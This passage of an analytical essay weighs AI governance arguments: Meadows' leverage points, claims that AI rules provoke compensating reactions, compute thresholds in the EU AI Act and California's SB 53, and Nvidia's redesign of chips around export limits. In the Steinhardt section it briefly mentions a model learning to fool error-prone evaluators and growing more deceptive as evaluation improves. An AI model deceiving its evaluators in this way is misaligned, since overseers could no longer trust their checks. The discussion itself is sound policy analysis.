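The coding studies don't fill this gap. Dorninger and colleagues recorded the kind of outcome each paper described, such as more efficient technology or lower emissions. Taheem and colleagues read plans, and Carey and Crammond read recommendations, which may never have led to anything. In all three studies, the researchers assumed from the start that the higher levels have more power. Two of the Australian obesity projects were randomised trials, the closest any of this work comes to an experiment. But the trials randomised when a community would start, and each community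 then acted on many levels at once, so the trials could measure what the whole programme achieved, but not whether a new goal achieved more than a new drinking fountain.

A fairer test would be difficult but possible. Coders who didn't know the outcomes could assign past policies to levels, using definitions fixed beforehand, and then compare how far each policy moved its target and at what cost. The sample would have to include failures, because people remember successful paradigm changes, such as the one about smoking, and forget campaigns that changed nobody's mind. A sample of famous cases would therefore make the levels at the top of the list look more effective than they are.

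Effort matters because stronger changes also take more work. Nabavi and Browne's diagram shows effort and reward growing together, and the Center likewise expects the most powerful changes to be the hardest. If both grow, the reward per unit of effort could rise, fall or stay the same as changes get stronger.

A made-up example shows how easily the order can flip. Suppose changing a paradigm would prevent 100 units of harm but has a 1% chance of success, while changing a number would prevent 4 units and has a 50% chance. The expected benefit is 1 unit for the paradigm and 2 for the number. If the chance of changing the paradigm were 5%, its expected benefit would be 5 units, well above the number's. None of the AI schemes includes estimates of these chances.

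### The list as a set of questions

People who use the list answer most of these objections by saying they never meant it as a measurement. Nabavi and Browne acknowledged in 2023 a notable absence of long-term experiments showing that policies improve when their makers consider Meadows' points, but replied that nobody could run controlled experiments on all the variables of a complex social system. They see the framework's value in helping people form hypotheses and organise a discussion when they are very uncertain. They supply questions for each zone. For parameters, these include what to measure and what resources are available. For pathways, they include who makes the rules and who lacks access to information, and for purpose, who will benefit and who will lose. They add that the zones are not a fixed hierarchy. s1m0n similarly offers the list as a tool for reflection, which is close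 to what Meadows intended.

This is a reasonable defence of using the list as a checklist. Someone who proposes a compute cap may well not have considered who will see the compute figures or what companies will compete on once they reach the cap, and the list prompts both questions. People without training in system dynamics can also use the list, which was one of Nabavi and Browne's aims.

Two of their supporting points are weaker. They take the fact that people still use the framework after more than twenty years as a sign that it is useful, but continued use mostly shows that people find it appealing. They also note that nobody can control every variable in a society, but the Australian trials randomised whole communities, so researchers can run experiments on parts of the question.

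If the list is only a prompt for questions, as this defence holds, it can't support the verdict that work on AI is misdirected because it sits at the bottom, since that verdict depends on the ranking being true. Nabavi and Browne largely stopped making it between 2022 and 2023, but Ruster's complaint about technical fixes still relies on it, and so does s1m0n's conclusion that parameters are the lowest leverage points and "not sufficient for long-term safety". Ruster and s1m0n may be right about the particular fixes they discuss, but to show it they would have to explain how companies, users or governments would get around those fixes, as s1m0n briefly does for compute caps.

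Researchers could test whether the questions help, which would be easier than testing the ranking. They could give the list to some groups of policymakers but not others, then have independent experts judge each group's plans. Nabavi and Browne ended their article by asking for real-world case studies of the framework.

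## The argument that AI policy will provoke compensating reactions

Other writers on AI governance set aside Meadows' ranking and focus on policy resistance, though few use the term. They argue that companies, users and governments will adjust to almost any rule about AI in ways that undo part of its effect. Most borrow the argument from complexity theory, which studies systems whose many parts adapt to one another, such as markets, cities and ecosystems.

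*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the broadest version of this claim. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, and sees policy as a series of moves in a game where each actor tries to keep or expand its power. A move in one area leads to compensating adjustments in others. Companies route around regulations, people find workarounds, states extend their authority into neighbouring areas, and AI systems adapt to constraints. The article concludes that heavy-handed regulation is likely to fail. It recommends combining measures such as transparency rules, public AI infrastructure and a right to contest automated decisions, and continuously checking whether the other actors are adapting to get around them.

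Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call their arguments largely conceptual, and the only work they cite for this one is John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, a book of maxims about how systems go wrong. Their best example of a reaction undoing a policy appears elsewhere, in a discussion of trust in algorithms. When the UK cancelled school exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and public outcry forced the government to return to teachers' assessments. This is little evidence of how AI companies would respond to a law.

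### Splitting a system to avoid a rule

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), Hugo Paz imagines a regulator that classifies AI used for hiring, credit or public services as high-risk and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight. In his scenario, companies respond by replacing a single decision-making system with a chain of smaller parts, such as a filter, a recommender and a person who mostly follows the recommendation. Each part stays below the threshold for the strict rules. Auditors examine the parts separately, but the discrimination comes from their combination.

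Suppose, for example, that applicants go through three filters, and each lets women through at 90% of the rate for men. If auditors accept any filter above 80%, they would accept all three. But women get through the whole chain at about 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the chain would fail the same audit.

Paz adds that smaller companies leave the market because they can't afford to comply, which strengthens the large ones. Meanwhile, the regulator sees high compliance and complete paperwork.

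The scenario is plausible but hypothetical. Paz calls it a pattern "repeatedly observed" without naming a case, and recommends simulating policies without running a simulation. Many employers already select people in stages, so finding a chain of filters after a law passed wouldn't show that the law had caused it. Paz also expects good compliance figures even when a rule fails, so those figures can't be evidence against the theory. Paz recommends measuring discrimination across the whole chain, which could provide such evidence.

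Even if companies split their systems, the offset depends on how many do so. Suppose 100 companies each cause one unit of harm a year, and complying with the rule would cut each company's harm by 40%. If 30 companies split their systems and carry on as before, the rule removes 28 units instead of 40, an offset of 30%. For the rule to backfire, harm at those 30 companies would have to rise from 30 units to more than 58. Paz's mechanism can therefore easily weaken a rule, but it would take a much larger reaction to cancel the rule's benefit.

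### The case for acting early

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the same theory to make a different argument. The feedback loops they describe run between models, data and users. For example, an algorithm's house price predictions can influence prices, which feed into its next predictions. Errors in one generation of language models can end up in the training data of the next. Neither loop involves a company reacting to a regulator, so the paper offers little direct support for the claim that AI policy will provoke compensating reactions.

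Kolt and colleagues are mainly concerned with delay, and they argue by analogy with pandemics, climate policy and financial regulation. A lockdown works best early, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. They think the same could apply to AI failures that spread quickly. If a fault in an automated trading tool affected 100 firms and the number doubled every month, a regulator that waited six months for better evidence would face 6,400 affected firms. They argue that the harm from waiting multiplies in this way, whereas the burden of acting early, such as adding safeguards after worrying interim test results, often just adds up. They therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence and revise their rules as they learn more. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "reasonably foreseeable",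 since failures that cascade through connected systems are hard to foresee.

Acting early leaves less time to work out how companies will respond, so it is important to be able to revise rules later. But a rule that is easy to revise is also easy for its opponents to remove. Kolt and colleagues list the 2023 US executive order on AI among their examples of adaptable frameworks and note that President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

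Supporters of adaptive regulation also disagree about how it should work. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want trigger conditions, possibly numerical, that signal when a government should step in. Kolt and colleagues suspect that regulators often do better with discretion, because nobody can list in advance every kind of information that should prompt a change. Discretion is harder to game because companies have no fixed threshold to stay just below, but it gives lobbyists more to argue about.

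### The earlier version and the replies to it

AI safety researchers were already making a version of this argument. Steinhardt's *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023) is mainly about neural networks, which it describes as complex adaptive systems, made of many interacting parts that adapt to their environment and change together. But many of its examples are policies. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, and they attract so many new drivers that congestion gets worse. A government caps emissions, and some companies invest in cleaner technology while others move to countries with fewer rules.

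Steinhardt's best example is the COVID-19 pandemic. People grew less cautious when case numbers fell and more cautious when they rose, so for parts of the pandemic each person with the virus infected about one other. This made many public health policies less effective. The feedback is a balancing loop like Meadows' thermostat, with public caution corresponding to the furnace.

Steinhardt's argument also conflicts with the advice to regulate provisionally and revise. Low doses of antibiotics can let surviving bacteria evolve resistance. Similarly, a model that first meets error-prone evaluators could learn to fool them, then get better at deception as the evaluators improve. Steinhardt would therefore start with strong oversight. Steinhardt doesn't claim that the same holds for companies, but if it does, they would learn to get around a weak rule that tightens each year. The regulator would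 have to weigh that risk against what it learns about companies by starting weak and revising.

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) includes these ideas and recommends Meadows' primer as further reading. Hendrycks had been an early proponent of the complex-systems view as a PhD student in Steinhardt's lab, and had developed it with Thomas Woodside. The section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* advises readers to look for the systemic factors behind a problem and to expect trial and error.

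Two of its examples are policies that people got around. Around 1900, Argentina taxed bachelors but exempted any man who could prove a woman had turned down his proposal, so bachelors paid women to say they had refused. More recently, a university campus banned single-use water bottles, and people who had forgotten their reusable ones bought more sugary bottled drinks.

One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that if people call a system complex partly because they find it hard to understand, then it is nearly true by definition that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt defines such systems by interaction and adaptation, which weakens this objection. A better objection was that most of the examples are single attempts, whereas authorities usually try again and learn from each failure. The reader also complained that the post used "interactions and feedback loops" as an all-purpose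 explanation and lacked a counterfactual. Steinhardt had argued that the separation of powers didn't stop the branches of the US government from expanding their powers, but hadn't asked whether the branches would have expanded them further without it.

Another commenter agreed with the post and thought it applied to modern civilisation as a whole, which keeps producing results people don't want, such as species extinction.

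Steinhardt discloses that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, supplied the post's examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control. A model or a person asked for cases of failed control will find some, so such a list can't show how common failure is.

A related dispute concerns whether AI's problems are "wicked", the planning theorists Rittel and Webber's term for social problems that by their nature have no final solution. The textbook classes AI safety as wicked to stress that it will need continual work. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that realistic and precise versions of AI's hard problems need not be wicked, although those that turn directly on human values come closer, because nobody can test a proposed solution or say when the work is done. The distinction is also useful for policy, since a regulator can determine whether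 a company has reported its safety incidents even if nobody can settle how much risk a society should accept.

### Simulating the reaction

A simulation could give an estimate instead of a list of examples. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes a working simulation, but it concerns students. It is part of CAPIRE, a project on why engineering students at Paz's university drop out, and it is agent-based, meaning that many individuals each follow their own rules. The simulated students start with backgrounds drawn from real data and choose courses, put in effort and give up according to rules fitted to how past students behaved. They face the real curriculum, whose longest chain of prerequisites has fourteen courses and takes at least seven semesters.

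Paz simulated changes to curriculum, teaching and enrolment rules, separately and together. Higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules had modest effects under the old curriculum and much larger ones once the prerequisite chains were shorter. But when the simulated university lowered barriers without helping students who arrived badly prepared, degrees took longer and no fewer students dropped out.

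Paz argues that the lessons from universities apply to the AI industry because both have the defining properties of complex adaptive systems, including feedback loops and strategic adaptation. But an effect can differ in size between systems with the same structure. In Meadows' example, a normal house and a draughty house have the same thermostat loop but settle at different temperatures. Paz's main finding is also about measures that strengthen one another, which is nearly the opposite of compensation. Paz concedes that the evidence comes from one university, and that universities meet little opposition when they try to keep their students, whereas AI regulators face wealthy companies with strong reasons to influence the rules.

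The AI counterpart exists only as a design. Paz proposes to simulate large companies, startups, academics, open-source developers and public bodies, each with its own costs and ways of adapting, and then to change the rules they face.

Other researchers ask large language models to play the companies and agencies. The results can sound convincing without being right. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used such simulations, 15 of which checked their results only for plausibility. Its benchmark compares predictions with the public record and covers 1,233 laws and other policy documents. For 679 policy cases, human annotators recorded whom the policy affected, what those actors did, and whether the policy helped or harmed them. The models learned from policies before 2024 and made predictions about later ones.

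Le and colleagues compared a single model that reasoned about all the actors at once with groups in which each model played one actor and some could exchange messages. A model with further training on the record was best at predicting whom a policy would help or harm, and simulating the actors separately did no better. The paper's running example is the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, which led chipmakers to lobby over the thresholds and China to impose controls of its own.

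Le and colleagues' benchmark scores the direction of a policy's impact on each actor, but not the size of that impact or the predicted actions. A simulation could therefore score well while being badly wrong about how much actors' reactions offset the policy. None of the works discussed here estimates how much of an AI policy's effect these reactions will undo.

Calibrating a model of Paz's hiring scenario would require data on each company's compliance costs, the cost of splitting a system, how many systems fell into each risk class before and after the rule, and how quickly companies responded. It would also require measuring discrimination across the whole hiring process, both at companies that split their systems and at companies that didn't. Paz notes that data on the AI industry are fragmented and commercially sensitive. Some of these data can't exist until a rule is in force, so the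 first countries to regulate will produce evidence that later ones could use.

### What would count as policy resistance

Unintended effects are easy to list after the fact. People retell the story of the bachelor tax because it went wrong in an amusing way, but few tell stories about rules that worked. Governments took lead out of petrol, for example, despite opposition from the companies that sold it. Reactions can also help a policy. The fifteen responses that Le and colleagues code include complying, adopting and supporting as well as lobbying and suing, and in Steinhardt's emissions example some companies bought cleaner technology.

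A legislator also can't use a general warning to predict which policy will fail or by how much. If every intervention provokes compensating reactions, the warning applies equally to a compute cap, a licensing law and the adaptive packages that these writers recommend. Its defenders could reply that they want policymakers to anticipate reactions, not to give up. The warning does give policymakers a good reason to ask who will respond to a law before passing it, but it is a poor reason to expect any particular law to fail.

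A case should therefore meet three conditions before it counts as policy resistance:

1. Someone changed their behaviour because of the policy.
2. There is a defensible estimate of what would have happened without the policy.
3. There is a measured offset, at least as a range.

Evidence for the first condition is stronger if the change began after the government announced the policy, was greatest where the rule was most costly, and didn't occur among similar actors the rule didn't cover. In the hiring scenario, this would mean finding that companies subject to the rule split their systems more often than similar companies in countries without it.

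The second and third conditions go together because the offset depends on the estimate of what would have happened without the policy. The 75% offset in the earlier chip stock example assumed that the stock would have stayed at 200 without the policy and settled at 175 with it. Suppose the forecast of 200 is uncertain by 5% either way. If the stock would have been 190 without the policy, the policy lowered it by 15 units out of a possible 100, and the offset was 85%. If it would have been 210, the policy lowered it by 35 units, and the offset was 65%. A small error in the forecast becomes a much larger error in the offset, so a range is more honest than a single figure.

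Several of the examples so far meet only the first condition:

| Example | Reaction to the policy | Outcome without the policy | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's bachelor tax | Men paid for false refusals | No estimate | Unknown |
| Campus ban on water bottles | People bought more sugary bottled drinks | No comparison with similar campuses | Unknown |
| UK exam algorithm | Public outcry | Some other way of grading | 100%, because the government withdrew it |
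| Romania's abortion ban | Illegal abortions | Roughly the old birth rate | Nearly 100% in the long run |
| Companies splitting hiring systems | Imagined | Not applicable | Unknown |

If small companies leave the market because compliance is expensive, as in Paz's scenario, that is a side effect of the rule and not an offset, because it doesn't restore any of the discrimination that the rule removed. An estimate of an offset also means little without a date, since reactions take time to build up. Political reactions are even harder to measure, because lobbyists often weaken a bill before it becomes law. Measuring the offset would then require knowing the direct effect of the original bill, which can't be observed because that version never took effect.

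## Numerical thresholds for training compute and chip performance

Several AI rules apply only above a numerical threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute takes on extra duties, and a company that makes chips faster than a certain speed needs a licence to sell them to China. These thresholds are parameters, the weakest of Meadows' twelve leverage points. Developers may exceed a training compute threshold, unlike the compute caps that some AI writers propose. The threshold only determines who has to follow the rules attached to it.

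### Why laws count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, considers it a useful proxy for how capable a model is. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, because they have to plan their use of chips, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

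Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

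California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must publish a short report when it releases the model. If the developer and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework.

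The main legislative changes of 2026 left both thresholds unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the EU threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed some duties that hadn't yet begun and rolled back nothing already in force. California's first official review of its definition is due by January 1, 2027.

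### How a fixed number loses coverage

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related each model's place on the scale to its training compute with a simple equation:

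C = k × log F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Compute and algorithms usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the models in each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family came from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year.

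To hold C constant while b rises by 0.297, log F has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore shrinks by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than the European threshold after about 1.3 years.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate. The three LLaMA families gave very different values of k, and Ho and colleagues put the plausible range at no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an analysis from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian American think tank, uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The table shows how long it would take at each rate before a capability that needs 10^26 operations today needs fewer than 10^25.

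| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after one year | Time until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Reason Foundation | 5.9 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 4 times | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, average | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 0.8 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train a model with a given capability would fall below the European threshold within one or two parliamentary terms. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training, which Ho and colleagues didn't have the data to check.

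In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied better evidence than any outside estimate. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. The count includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to a clarification reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

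Those models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework, but the framework needs to cover only the models above the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require safety reports on the others, though Anthropic can still publish them. The European threshold would cover any of them trained with more than 10^25 operations.

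Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. This matters for the sixfold figure because Ho and colleagues needed compute figures for the most capable models, which most companies don't publish. If outsiders have overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, then algorithms have contributed more than the equation implies, and the true rate is above sixfold.

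### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold can also cover more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such forecasts may be too high, since they also start from outside estimates of compute. Still, Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross the European threshold within months. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold.

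So a fixed threshold can cover more and more ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones. The Reason Foundation objects that SB 53's threshold will flag old, inefficient models and miss new ones that are just as powerful.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Suppose the aim is to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and training such a model takes 10^26 operations in 2026. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the threshold would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^25 in 2027 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028, and it would cover more and more developers. If the aim is to catch only the handful of most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run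 so far, would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

California's legislators chose the second aim, at least for the review, which is supposed to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But they justified the law by the risk of catastrophe, and a model doesn't become less dangerous because a rival has trained a bigger one.

None of this is policy resistance. Developers look for more efficient algorithms because compute is expensive, and they would do so even if no legislature had set a threshold of 10^26. A law can lose most of its coverage this way even when the offset is zero, because nobody has changed their behaviour in response to it.

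### Have developers trained below the line on purpose?

There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a training run to stay under a legal threshold. Kaplan's disclosure is probably not a sign of it, because backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A company avoiding the threshold would stop just short of it to get as much compute as possible.

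Large developers also have little incentive to keep models below the thresholds. If a developer already has one model above California's threshold, keeping the next one below it would only save it from writing a report on a model that probably cost many millions of dollars to train, and would make that model less capable. Staying below the European threshold would save more work, but 10^25 operations is a tight limit for a company that wants to compete at the frontier.

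Researchers could look for avoidance the way economists look for people who keep their income just under a tax bracket. If developers were avoiding the thresholds, models would bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and only after legislators announced the number. But developers rarely publish exact figures. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but on the same forum thread he reworked the estimate on the assumption that the true figure was a quarter of that. Errors of this size would hide any bunching.

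A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would have some room to do so. SB 53 counts the operations used to train a model and to modify it afterwards, but its definition doesn't mention those used to generate training data with another model. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimate because the hidden compute would have distorted it.

So far, the visible reactions to these thresholds have been political. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's supporters narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, including by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models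 below the compute threshold.

### Chips built to fit the limit

American limits on chip performance drew a much clearer reaction. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, in order to slow China's military use of AI. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

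Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, had a leading product, the A100, that narrowly met both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same for its next generation, turning the H100 into the H800. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could slow the link and leave the processing score far above the limit.

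The US government rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the link speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It added a test of performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from selling many small, dense chips instead of one large one. It also created a lower tier, starting at a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, in which exporters had to notify the government before selling to China.

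Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1% below the lower tier. Its density was also just below the level at which a chip under that tier would have needed a notification. Nvidia made a similar adjustment to its top gaming card, the RTX 4090. The original scored 5,285, and the Chinese version scored 4,707, under the 4,800 limit for consumer products.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
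|---|---|---|---|
| H100, which needed a licence from the start | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, designed for the 2022 rule | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, designed for the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much each redesigned chip offset the controls. Suppose that a Chinese company would have bought an H100 without controls, and nothing with controls if no redesigned chip had been available. An H800 restored all of the lost processing speed and 44% of the link speed. An H20 restored only 15% of the processing speed, so the 2023 rewrite was far more effective at limiting the quantity it measured. But the H20 had the H100's full link speed and faster memory. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so for that purpose Chinese buyers lost much less than 85% of the H100's performance.

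These figures are for a single chip, and the total offset depends on how many chips people bought. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H100. Estimating the total would also require knowing how many H100s Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how many chips they obtained in other ways.

Nvidia's redesigns complied with the rules, and any company in its position would have been tempted to make them. Nvidia sells each design many thousands of times, so a chip that scores 1% below a limit instead of 1% above it can be worth billions of dollars. A language model developer gains nothing comparable by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. This difference probably explains why chip performance thresholds led to redesigns and training compute thresholds, as far as outsiders can see, have not.

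Speed also mattered, since Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule in about a month and the government then took a year to respond to Nvidia. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that let China do advanced AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 went on sale anyway, and the government didn't require a licence for it until April 2025. It then extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, the two features that the 2023 score had left out. By July it had reversed course and said it would grant the licences.

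### Ways to repair a threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, but argue that it only has to work as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, whose developers would have to notify a regulator and evaluate them. The evaluation results, rather than the compute figure, would then help determine which safeguards each model needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

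This addresses the complaint about catching too many models, because a closer look can clear a harmless model with little effort. Models that the filter lets through never get a closer look, so the complaint about missing some remains. The first filter should therefore be set low, and efficiency gains are a reason to keep lowering it. Political pressure in Europe has instead been to raise it.

Clauses that let thresholds be updated would help if they worked quickly. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. California's bill at one stage gave the Attorney General a similar power, but the final version replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature from the state's Department of Technology. The first are due fifteen months after the law was signed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26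 operations at the signing will need about 1.1 × 10^25 by then, and legislators would still have to pass an amendment to change the threshold.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training used little compute. An analysis published by the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the view that the AI Act needs such indicators alongside its compute threshold, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

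Kaplan's published data show how misleading a single training measure can be. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the figures: GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all OpenAI models, had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan expects that such a limit could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. That would be a clear case of policy resistance.

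Capability tests also have weaknesses. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks stop being informative within months or years, and that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the compute a model uses to answer. A developer that wanted a low score could probably arrange one, but disguising a data centre is harder.

Company size is the most stable trigger, since better algorithms don't change a company's revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does, stops a large company from avoiding the law by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But SB 53 requires a large developer to pass both the revenue and compute thresholds, so the revenue threshold can't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If passing either threshold were enough, the law would cover every general-purpose model from a company with over $500 million in revenue, including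 many that pose no special danger, and could still miss a small company with a very capable model. SB 53 states that smaller companies may come to pose significant risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Whether a threshold is only a parameter

The 10^26 training-compute threshold is a number, which ranks 12th on Meadows' list, while the duties it triggers are rules and information flows, which rank 5th and 6th. Meadows made an exception for parameters that set off something higher on the list, and a threshold partly fits it. If developers can build frontier models below the threshold, the reporting rules remain in force but apply to fewer and fewer of the models they were written for. A threshold can therefore disable the higher-ranked rules, but even a perfectly placed one achieves at most what those rules achieve.

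The effect of changing a threshold also depends on how many models fall between the old and new values. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 would probably change almost nothing, but lowering it to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models it covers by 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

Meadows' advice to look at who has power over the rules fits this case better than her low ranking of numbers as leverage points. California's legislators argued over a revenue figure, but moving the power to adjust the definitions from an official to the legislature may matter more. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, updating a threshold one year late loses as much coverage as initially setting it six times too high.

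## Chip export controls and China's own chipmaking

Nvidia's redesigned chips were one of the milder reactions to the American export controls. Critics of the controls worry more about a slower reaction, in which China builds its own chips because the United States cut it off from the best ones. They argue that this reaction will offset more than 100% of the controls' effect, leaving the United States worse off than if it had kept selling.

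Whether they are right depends on whether one measures self-sufficiency or total compute. Self-sufficiency is the share of a country's AI chips that it makes itself. Total compute is all the computing capacity its companies can use, whoever made the chips. Suppose a country imports 90 chips a year and makes 10. A ban cuts imports to 30, and domestic factories respond by doubling their output to 20. Self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 40%, but the country gets 50 chips a year instead of 100.

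### The controls from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. A year later it extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American tools. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips and makes most of the world's advanced ones. According to a timeline from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global (2025), Huawei unveiled its high-end Kirin 9020 phone processor four years later, although it had quietly sold a phone with a Chinese-made chip in 2023.

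In December 2020 the department listed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC already lacked the machines it most needed to replace TSMC, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had blocked exports of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. These machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

The October 2022 US controls applied to all of China and covered chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment limits in 2023. The United States revised its rules that October, and according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the stated purpose was to close loopholes and restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that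 sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest of the controls, came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world, and its stated aim was also broader. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the government wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to destinations that accepted security conditions.

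The Trump administration loosened the controls, though not consistently. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In July it promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August none had shipped under the new licences, and that Nvidia and the government hadn't finalised an agreement for Nvidia to hand over 15% of the revenue.

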